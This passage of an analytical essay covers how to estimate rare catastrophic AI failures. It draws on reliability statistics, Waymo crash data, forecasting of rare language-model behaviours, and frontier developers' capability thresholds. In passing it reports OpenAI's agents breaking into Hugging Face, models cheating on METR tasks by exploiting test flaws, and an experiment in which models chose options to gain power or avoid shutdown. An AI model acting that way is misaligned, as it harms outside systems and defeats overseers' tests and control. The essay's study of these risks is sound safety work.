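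They also explain why software lacks the safety margins of other engineering. Engineers can load a bridge well beyond any traffic it will carry and infer that it is safe under normal loads. Software tends to fail on unusual combinations of inputs, not because one measurable load is too high. Task size may be a partial exception for AI agents, since Song and Cai's agents broke down as the number of facts to track rose.

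One answer is to design the system so that it doesn't need such reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which analysts could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to have separate protection. For the hosting company, the equivalent is backups that its AI system has no permission to change.

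Ashmore (2014) is more optimistic in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. The two positions are compatible because the feasibility of testing depends on how low a failure rate it must demonstrate. Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is often feasible. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

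### Miles without a driver

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. For each, they calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel:

| What the miles must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
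|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% below the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles when the study was published. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before release.

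The operators didn't try to gather all the evidence before carrying passengers. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, carried them while it gathered the evidence. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) cites work that calls this "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company uses its record at one scale to justify moving to the next. The cited work treats the practice as inevitable, but because the early claims have a real chance of being wrong, it proposes a way to limit the risk.

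By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) reports the company's own comparison with human drivers in the same cities, which found 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, studied about 50 million of those miles, driven from 2021 to 2024. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. An early study of 7.1 million miles, summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), found 80% fewer crashes with injuries. The estimated reduction in these crashes has therefore stayed at about 80% while the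 miles increased almost fortyfold.

Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that Waymo's cars are compared with average human traffic, which includes old cars without automatic emergency braking. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, in a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars, which partly answers the objection.

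The IIHS study has other limits. In Austin, it found that Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* explains that the IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo because other companies don't have to disclose their mileage.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo has driven 271 million miles, almost the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would need if it had no deaths. At the national average, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance. After years of driving in several cities, Waymo can show that its cars injure fewer people, but Clubic reports that it still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

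Driverless cars are also easier to assess than most AI agents. A crash is hard to miss, driving is much the same every day, and decades of records show how often people crash. Nobody has comparable records of how often engineers destroy customers' data, and the hosting company might not notice a ruined backup for months.

### Failures that tests could not have revealed

On 28 April 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large section of its cabin roof at 24,000 feet above Hawaii. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the plane. Engineers had believed that a crack in the aircraft's skin would grow slowly until it met a reinforcing strap, where the skin would flap open and let the pressure out safely. Boeing had tested the design, partly by pressurising a section of fuselage 150,000 times. The Aloha aircraft had made fewer than 90,000 flights. But over 19 years, much of it in salty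 air, the glue in its joints had failed, and many tiny cracks had formed along a row of rivets and joined up. The tests had not reproduced this, because the engineers' theory gave them no reason to include it.

The sociologist John Downer used this case in 2011 to define an epistemic accident as one that happens because a belief about a technology turns out to be false, although people had good reasons to hold it. Unlike Perrow's normal accident, it needs neither complexity nor tight coupling, since one mistaken belief about metal is enough. Also unlike a normal accident, it can happen again to every copy of the design until someone corrects the belief, and engineers can learn from it. Downer expected epistemic accidents to be most common in new kinds of technology, where beliefs have had the least time to be tested.

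More testing of the same kind doesn't help, because the 3/n limit holds only for the conditions in the test. Littlewood and Strigini suggest estimating the chance that an assumption is false and, to be cautious, assuming that the system fails if it is. If the hosting company thinks there is a 1% chance that its test servers differ from the live ones in some way that matters, three billion clean trials would not reduce that chance.

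An AI test can also rest on its designer's mistaken belief. Suppose the hosting company checks for lost data by confirming after every change that all the files still exist. An agent that overwrites files with scrambled contents would pass every time. Downer's argument gives no rate for such accidents, since nobody can count the accepted beliefs that will later prove false. It does suggest that the danger is greater for AI than for aircraft, because engineers can explain a language model's behavior far less completely than an aircraft's.

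### Forecasting failures that have not happened

Even in a test with no failures, some trials may have come closer to failing than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, used this information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They ran tests much smaller than a model's use after release and forecast how it would behave at that larger scale.

Jones and colleagues first estimate the chance that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, which they call the query's elicitation probability. A model's answers vary, so a query that gets a harmless answer on the first attempt might get a harmful one on the thousandth. They estimate the probability by asking the same query hundreds of times or, when the behaviour is writing one specific harmful text, by calculating it from the model's internals.

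Next, Jones and colleagues look only at the riskiest queries. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century, suggests that the extremes of many distributions follow a common pattern. The researchers convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare they are.

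Finally, they extend the line to the number of queries expected after release. On this line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies log(1/p) for the riskiest query by the same factor. In an invented example, the company tests 1,000 requests. The tenth riskiest draws out the behaviour once in 10,000 answers, and the riskiest does so once in 1,000:

| Number of requests | log₁₀(1/p) for the riskiest | Chance that it draws out the behaviour |
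|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 1 in 49 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.27 | 1 in 18 |

If the company tried each of its 1,000 test requests once, it would probably see no failure. According to the forecast, it should expect a million requests to include one that fails on about 5% of attempts.

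### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tried to forecast whether Anthropic's models would give instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 substances, made forecasts from a small sample, and checked them against the rest. Forecasts for the riskiest query came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so a minority of the forecasts were far off. With an error that large, a disaster forecast to happen once a century could happen every two years.

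The direction of the error matters too. Their method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest ten.

A second experiment was closer to unintended behaviour. Jones and colleagues gave a model instructions for many jobs, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option meant gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast for the worst instruction was wrong by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no tested instruction had made the model more likely than not to choose that option. Developers most need a forecast in those cases, because testing has not revealed a problem.

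### What breaks the forecast

The method assumes that queries after release come from the same source as those in the test. Jones and colleagues drew both sets from one pool, so they did not study what happens when use changes. They note that attackers adapt to a model and that people use models in new settings. They also tested forecasts for at most a thousand times as many queries as the sample, because longer ones would cost too much to check. They expect the line to continue to billions of queries. A forecast from 1,000 tests to the hosting company's 100 million changes would extend a hundred times further than the longest one they checked.

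The line also fails if some queries belong to a different and rarer kind. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the arithmetic. If a share ε of all queries is of the rare kind, a test uses m queries and the released system receives N, then

chance that the rare kind is missing from the test but appears after release ≈ e^(−mε) × (1 − e^(−Nε))

Suppose one request in 100,000 is of the rare kind that causes the disaster. A test of 1,000 requests has a 99% chance of including none of them, yet a system that later receives a million requests should get about ten. If the test includes none, the line would fit the ordinary requests very well but would not account for the rare ones, much as Boeing's tests contained no trace of failed glue.

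The method is even harder to apply to agents that work for hours. One query becomes a task of hundreds of steps, so measuring its elicitation probability means restoring the environment and repeating the whole task many times. The agent's behavior may also depend on what has accumulated in that environment, such as the messages that OpenAI's agents left for one another, which a sample of short, separate questions would not include.

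The forecast doesn't apply to a new model, because it relies on the ten highest probabilities from the old one. The method doesn't predict how those probabilities would change with more capability.

### Later work on rare failures

Work since 2025 has mostly improved the inputs to these forecasts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives a way to precisely estimate the probability of a single rare event, and suggests using such estimates in the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues. This could reduce the noise in the ten points used to fit the line, but it would not reveal kinds of query missing from the sample.

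*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses extreme-value theory to predict the risk from unseen queries. Its data were 309 harmful requests in 25 wordings each. A random 30% of these queries served as the test and the other 70% as the release. This is an easy trial because the forecast covers only about twice as many queries as the test, and most requests would have wordings in both the test and the release.

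Developers face the same limit. OpenAI estimates how often a model misbehaves by running it on prompts that resemble real use, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that this method can't measure the rate precisely when the behaviour is rare enough. Searching deliberately for bad behaviour finds more of it, but doesn't show how often it would occur in ordinary use. A developer could test its forecasting more rigorously by publishing a forecast before release and comparing it with a count of actual cases a year later.

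### A fixed system and its successor

Testing and forecasting both estimate the error rate of one system in one kind of use. If the hosting company kept the same model, the same work and the same permissions, its record would grow by 100 million changes a year, and the limit of 3/n would keep falling. Jones and colleagues also suggest updating the forecast during use, which would give some warning if the riskiest queries were getting worse.

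Replacing the model resets the count. If the company replaces it every six months, each model makes 50 million changes. Even a perfect record over that period rules out only rates above three catastrophes in six months. No model would stay in service long enough for its record to show that it causes fewer than one catastrophe in ten years.

The company might argue that several earlier models from the same developer proved safe. Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula for this case. If all n earlier products met a requirement, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). That is 86% after five good models and 99% after 98. The formula assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for a model built to do things they could not. Engineers can sometimes rely on an earlier product's record if they change one part at a time, but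 only if the parts interact simply, and training a new model can change its behaviour anywhere.

Predicting a successor's rate of catastrophic errors requires knowing how that rate changes with capability, but these errors are too rare to measure even for one model. Common errors are measurable, but using them as a guide assumes that catastrophes remain the same fraction of all errors. That assumption is unsafe because the fraction can change in either direction. Waymo's injury crashes were 82% below the human rate and its serious ones 95% below, so someone who had assumed the human ratio of serious crashes to all injury crashes would have overestimated serious crashes more than threefold. In the hosting company's case, the catastrophic fraction rose because the new system could alter backups.

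The company can still limit what it risks on an unproven model. It could give the new model a small part of the work, keep the backups out of its reach, and expand its work and access only as it builds a record. The first stages would carry a risk that no test has ruled out, but if the model failed then, a few customers would lose some hours of work, and the company would learn of the failure while the old model was still available.

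## How well have pre-set capability thresholds worked?

Since 2023, the companies that build the most advanced AI systems have each published a policy in which they define certain capability levels in advance and commit to stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. A capability threshold works only if serious harm becomes likely at about that level and the developer notices when a model reaches it. Disasters are too rare to show whether the levels are in the right place. But developers have had to decide several times whether a model had reached one, and their documents show how hard they found it.

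### Compute, capability and estimated risk

A company or regulator first has to choose what to measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three options: training compute, capability and risk. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a very imperfect guide to danger, but a developer can calculate it before training starts, so the paper recommends using it to pick out models that need a closer look. Capability is a better guide and is easier to measure than risk, so it can trigger safeguards. Risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm, is what people ultimately care about, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI.

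Other industries set limits directly on risk. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. An AI company might similarly require that its system not raise the chance of a cyberattack of a given size by more than a given number of percentage points.

Koessler and colleagues recommend starting from such a limit and working backwards. A company models how a capability could lead to harm, sets the threshold at the capability level where the risk would exceed the limit, and works out which safeguards would bring the risk back down. The hosting company could do this with the four-factor formula. It would estimate how volume, checks and permissions would change with better models, and look for the point at which the total passes its limit of one catastrophe in ten years.

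A fixed limit makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk a model poses is acceptable once the model is ready. But it also gives the company a reason to produce low risk estimates, and somebody has to weigh harm against benefit to set the limit. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to do that. In 2024 they found that developers had no clear limits on the risk they would accept, so nobody could tell whether their capability thresholds kept risk low enough.

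### What the thresholds cover

| Framework | What triggers extra duties |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations of training compute |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.3 (May 2026) | Helping people make chemical or biological weapons; doubling the pace of AI progress |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | "High" and "Critical" levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement |
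| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) | "Critical capability levels" in weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, and evading human control |

The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses systemic risk, but the developer may argue that it doesn't. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. OpenAI's framework may soon change, since Axios reported in August 2026 that the company planned to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face incident.

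None of the companies' thresholds is about accidental error. Those for weapons and cyberattacks concern people misusing a model, and Google DeepMind's level for evading control concerns a model with its own goals. The EU comes closest, because the preamble to its AI Act lists "major accidents" among the possible harms, but its threshold is based on compute, which does not measure errors.

The thresholds for AI research matter indirectly, because if AI speeds up AI development, models may improve faster than companies can adapt their checks. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author, Anthropic warned investors in 2026 that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as its Claude models sped up its own work.

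The record of pre-set thresholds is still relevant to unintended error, because predicting any kind of danger point requires naming a level in advance and recognising when AI reaches it.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It consisted of if-then commitments, which required the company to adopt stricter safeguards if a model gained certain abilities. When Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 in February 2026, it said it had found the pre-set thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected (Anthropic, 2026). Models had clearly come close to some thresholds, but the company could not tell whether they had passed them.

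Its example of this "zone of ambiguity" is biology. Anthropic can quickly test whether a model knows the biology needed to make a weapon, and a model that fails is probably not dangerous in this way. By 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of these tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. It couldn't argue strongly that the risk was high either, because answering questions is different from helping an untrained person succeed in a laboratory.

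Only slower evidence, such as trials with people, could settle the matter. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus. Some could use AI models, and the others had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group (four people) and 7% of the internet group (five people) completed the core tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance.

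A trial of this size would fail to detect even a true doubling of the success rate about seven times in ten. The trial also tested mid-2025 models, and stronger ones were available by the time the results came out. Anthropic gives this delay as one reason that laboratory trial results remain ambiguous.

Anthropic adopted the safeguards without being sure they were necessary. This was cautious, but it undermined another purpose of the thresholds, which was to persuade governments and competitors to act when one was crossed. The company acknowledges that "we might have crossed it" is a weak argument for asking others to act.

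### OpenAI's critical level

OpenAI's cybersecurity classifications show how quickly a doubtful case can become a definite one. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the model's system card. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical", the highest level. On 1 September, 25 days later and about seven months after the GPT-5.3-Codex decision, *Path to Astra* named Astra as OpenAI's first model at that level.

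Those 25 days were the time OpenAI took to become sure, not a sign that the model's ability had jumped, since OpenAI was assessing the same model throughout. OpenAI acted before it was certain, and in August it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. But its agents had already broken into Hugging Face in July, before it had declared any model Critical, so the threshold gave no protection against that break-in.

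### Tests that run out

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of what AI agents can do. METR gives a model tasks that take skilled people from seconds to many hours, fits a curve to how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and finds the length at which it succeeds half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), this length was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, though a later correction lowered recent values by up to 20%.

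In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A model's horizon is the task length at which it would fail half the time. METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. When a model succeeds at nearly all the tasks in a set, its horizon is longer than the longest task, and any estimate of it is mostly guesswork.

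In June 2026, METR's estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating, which means passing a test by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the work. Counting those runs as failures gives the low figure. The high figure is 24 times as long, a gap of about 18 months of progress if horizons double roughly every four months, as Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). A developer that had set a threshold at a 40-hour working week could not have told from these estimates whether the model had passed it.

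Anthropic had the same trouble with its tests of AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the relevant threshold, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. By August, its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate" (Benzinga, 2026), meaning they no longer registered improvements, and Anthropic lowered its confidence in its assessment.

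Designers make tests hard enough to challenge the models they have, but a capability threshold normally lies above those models. So any fixed set of tests is most likely to become too easy as a model approaches the threshold, which is when the developer most needs them.

The tests in the first version of Anthropic's policy were meant to give warning before a model reached a threshold, with a sixfold buffer in scale to allow for surprises. When Anthropic reviewed the policy's first year, it found that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer. Its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence, so it had relied on observation and "rough predictions". Anthropic judged the risk minimal because capability was still improving smoothly with scale, but it noted that it might need quantitative predictions later.

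### A threshold at twice the speed

The threshold for AI research became the hardest test of whether a company could recognise its own line. In version 3.0, Anthropic described the level as AI compressing two years of progress into one. It clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the pace at which AI capabilities improve, not the productivity of its researchers. In effect, the threshold is a ratio:

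acceleration = current rate of progress ÷ rate of progress before AI did much of the research

Anthropic meets the threshold when this ratio reaches 2, AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

A ratio of two rates is hard to measure quickly. Suppose an index of AI ability normally rises by 15 points a year. Over six months, it would rise by 13.5 points at 1.8 times the normal rate and by 15 points at twice the normal rate. If each model's score is uncertain by two or three points, evaluators could not tell the two rates apart. Evaluators could wait for more models, but by then the faster research would already have happened.

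Anthropic's assessments moved through 2026 as follows:

| Date | Source | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | AI speeds up research, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| August | The private version of the same report | The best estimate is just below 2, but exceeding 2 is plausible |
| 5 November | METR | Progress is about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times is possible |
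| 9 November | Anthropic, on its newest model | The model has not met the threshold, but this is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing | The company has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models |

METR had been questioning Anthropic's assessments since the spring. METR (2026) found that the automated research section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, it judged that a staff survey's sample was too small and its questions too coarse to show much. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* added that the report relied substantially on nonpublic evidence.

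METR had far more access in the autumn, when its researchers spent 11 weeks studying scores for unreleased models and data on staffing and computing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

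Both ranges include the threshold of 2, so the data are compatible with a speed-up above or below it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR calculated from the private August report that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. With uncertainty this large, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful. The public statement that the figure was below 2 was defensible, but, as METR suggested, "roughly 2" would have been more informative.

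Employees' impressions did not settle it either. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* But progress had only about doubled. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster staff may spend their time on less important work or waiting for computers.

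Anthropic may have crossed the threshold months before it announced that it had. METR called this plausible for the models that existed on 15 July in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), though it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by then. If they are wrong, the announcement came almost four months late. According to Zinner, Anthropic told investors that it had in the past identified an acceleration only after it happened.

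The November announcement used a clause that lets Anthropic act on what it expects as well as on what it observes. This is the right response to evidence that arrives late, and it makes the threshold much closer to a real prediction. But outsiders cannot check the prediction. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a "roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

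### Forecasts against outcomes

Averages over many tests have been fairly predictable. Epoch AI found, from data up to December 2025, that the best score on its public index was rising by about 15 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so at that rate the best score would have been about 166 in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 that month.

Scores on single benchmarks have risen much less regularly. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The best score rose from about 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026 to 62.7% in September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, on a corrected set of problems. Nobody could have predicted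 from the smooth index which benchmark would jump, or when.

A capability threshold is usually about one ability, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, so it resembles a single benchmark more than an index of many. A forecaster who predicts the index well may still be months or years wrong about when a model will cross the threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues' advice to measure smaller steps could help if the developer knows which steps the ability requires.

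The smooth public trend may also hide changes inside the companies. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at released models could still claim that the pace had not changed. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included, and outsiders rarely see those models' scores.

Expert forecasts have tended to be too low. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert in its surveys was substantially underestimating AI progress. thezvi gives two more cases. METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up work by only 15% to 30% in 2026.

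These forecasters had unusually good information and still erred in the same direction. A developer that plans its safeguards around the median expert's date should therefore expect to need them sooner, although the next forecasts won't necessarily be too low.

### Did the thresholds lead to better safeguards?

Anthropic argues that its thresholds worked as deadlines even when they failed as measurements. To meet its own standard for weapons-related risks, the company developed classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and put the full set of safeguards in place in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. California, New York and the EU later began requiring developers to publish frameworks.

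Anthropic reports in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it also met a later goal almost three months early, by building an automated system to search for ways around its biological weapons classifiers. Three weeks after the announcement on AI research, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would delay the first stage of training its next model from November to January and move more than 100 additional employees to safety work. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The timing suggests that the threshold may have influenced the decision, but Amodei had been calling for the whole industry to slow down since September, so he might have made the same decision without it.

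A safeguard triggered by a threshold can also fail unnoticed. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its classifiers had contained a gap for eleven months, and it revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

The main criticism is that Anthropic changed its rules as they began to constrain it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will "modify their threshold or find some other way to ignore this event". He also expects developers to act if a model is obviously dangerous but has not technically crossed the threshold. He thinks they should honour the threshold in both cases, because a commitment means little if it applies only when the developer agrees with it.

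The policy's version history provides some support for this. Anthropic missed a three-month deadline for testing by three days, then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it activated its stricter safeguards, it stopped requiring those safeguards to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as employees trying to steal a model, and called this a minor revision. Version 3.0 then separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that this version abandoned the company's promise to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was under control. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei responded with a list of costly decisions that Anthropic had made for safety, including strictly filtering biological content and delaying its Mythos model.

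Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because some of the safeguards planned for the highest levels may be impossible for one company to build. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later levels to make compliance easy, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

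Barkett and colleagues' test for telling learning from drift gives a mixed result here, because Anthropic made some parts of its policy stricter and others weaker. In March 2025 it added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes, and in April 2026 it gave a body that oversees the company the power to approve outside reviewers. It has also tightened its rules on publishing risk assessments, but weakened its commitment to stop. Anthropic said it rewrote the policy partly because governments and other companies had not acted, which fits the competitive pressure that Barkett and colleagues describe. But it also cited what it had learned about ambiguous tests, and other evidence supports that, since METR, with access to private data, also could not say for certain whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

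## Should a threshold be set on capability at all?

Even if Anthropic and METR had agreed on whether the company had crossed its threshold, they would have learned little about accidents, because the chance of a catastrophic error also depends on what people let a system do and how they check it. Some researchers would therefore measure how people use AI, how closely systems depend on one another, or how much damage a system could do before anyone stops it.

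### The case for capability

A developer can test a model's capability before anyone uses it. Training compute is the only earlier signal, and it is much cruder. Capability is also what a developer controls most directly, because customers decide how much work to give a model, what it may change and who checks it. If a model is published for anyone to download, the developer's last chance to act is at release.

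Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, explains that developers test for certain capabilities because they see them as precursors of harm. The paper recommends capability tests for harm that a model causes by succeeding at something people don't want, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, but not for harm it causes by failing at something they do want. This makes sense because someone building a weapon chooses the setting and avoids other people's checks, so the model's ability matters most. An accident with a company's database, by contrast, happens in a setting that the company arranged.

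Capability still affects accidents, because people give more capable systems more authority and because capability can help an agent get past a barrier, as OpenAI's agents did before they reached Hugging Face. A company can therefore use a capability threshold as a reminder to review its checks. But the threshold would miss a weak system with dangerous permissions, such as the 737 MAX's MCAS software, which was given more authority without getting any better at its job.

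### Does slow adoption keep people safe?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and argue that its risks arise mainly from deployment. New methods can appear quickly, but companies need time to turn them into products, and people need longer to change how they work. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

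Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. They also describe a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet recognised the illness.

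On this view, people give a system authority only after it has worked reliably on less important jobs, so a system that lacks common sense fails before anyone trusts it with a dangerous job. Market pressure also favors caution. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four driverless car developers and find that the more careful ones did better commercially, though four companies are too few to establish a rule. If they are right, people would hand over authority slowly enough to learn from small accidents, and a capability threshold would add little protection against large ones.

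Driverless cars fit this account fairly well, but software does not. The firm that He and colleagues studied attributed most of its code changes to AI within a year of telling its engineers to produce more. Other companies let agents act on live databases with little more than an instruction to be careful. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that these were low-stakes uses, since most of the owners recovered their data. But the owners didn't know whether they could recover it, and so how high the stakes were, until they looked for a backup.

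Success on easy jobs is also weak evidence about harder ones, as Song and Cai found when they gave agents more facts to track.

### One update, thousands of agents

Slow adoption offers less protection once many companies use the same model. Suppose 20,000 companies decide over five years to let an agent write to their databases, and the developer then replaces the agent's model overnight. All 20,000 are now trusting a new model because of the old one's record.

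Suppose also that the new model deletes a needed file once in every 100,000 jobs, and that each company gives it 50 jobs a day. Together the companies run a million jobs a day, so about ten of them lose a file daily. A single company would lose one about every five and a half years and would probably put it down to bad luck, so the people at each deployment can't always see the danger, even though the harm may occur there. Only someone who collects reports from all the companies, most likely the developer, could see the pattern within days.

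The companies could limit the problem by staying on the old model while they test the new one, if the developer lets them. Updates also spread repairs quickly, as when Tesla added the new driver warnings to its recalled cars through a software update.

Narayanan and Kapoor recognise a version of this danger when they write that a company's AI agent that controlled almost every consumer device might cause "catastrophically widespread data loss". They regard this mainly as a problem of concentrated power and want many competing models so that one flaw can't affect everyone. They also leave military AI out of their analysis. Their argument for slow and safe adoption is therefore weakest where many users depend on one supplier or where rivals are military adversaries.

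### Harm that spreads

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, doubt that anyone can forecast catastrophic harm from the behaviour of one AI system. Complexity theory studies systems with many interacting parts, such as ecosystems and financial markets, in which small changes can have very large effects. For example, a power cut can disable the internet connections that help control the grid, causing more power cuts. Kolt and colleagues expect AI to behave similarly because many products share a few underlying models, and because companies are connecting those products to one another and to essential services.

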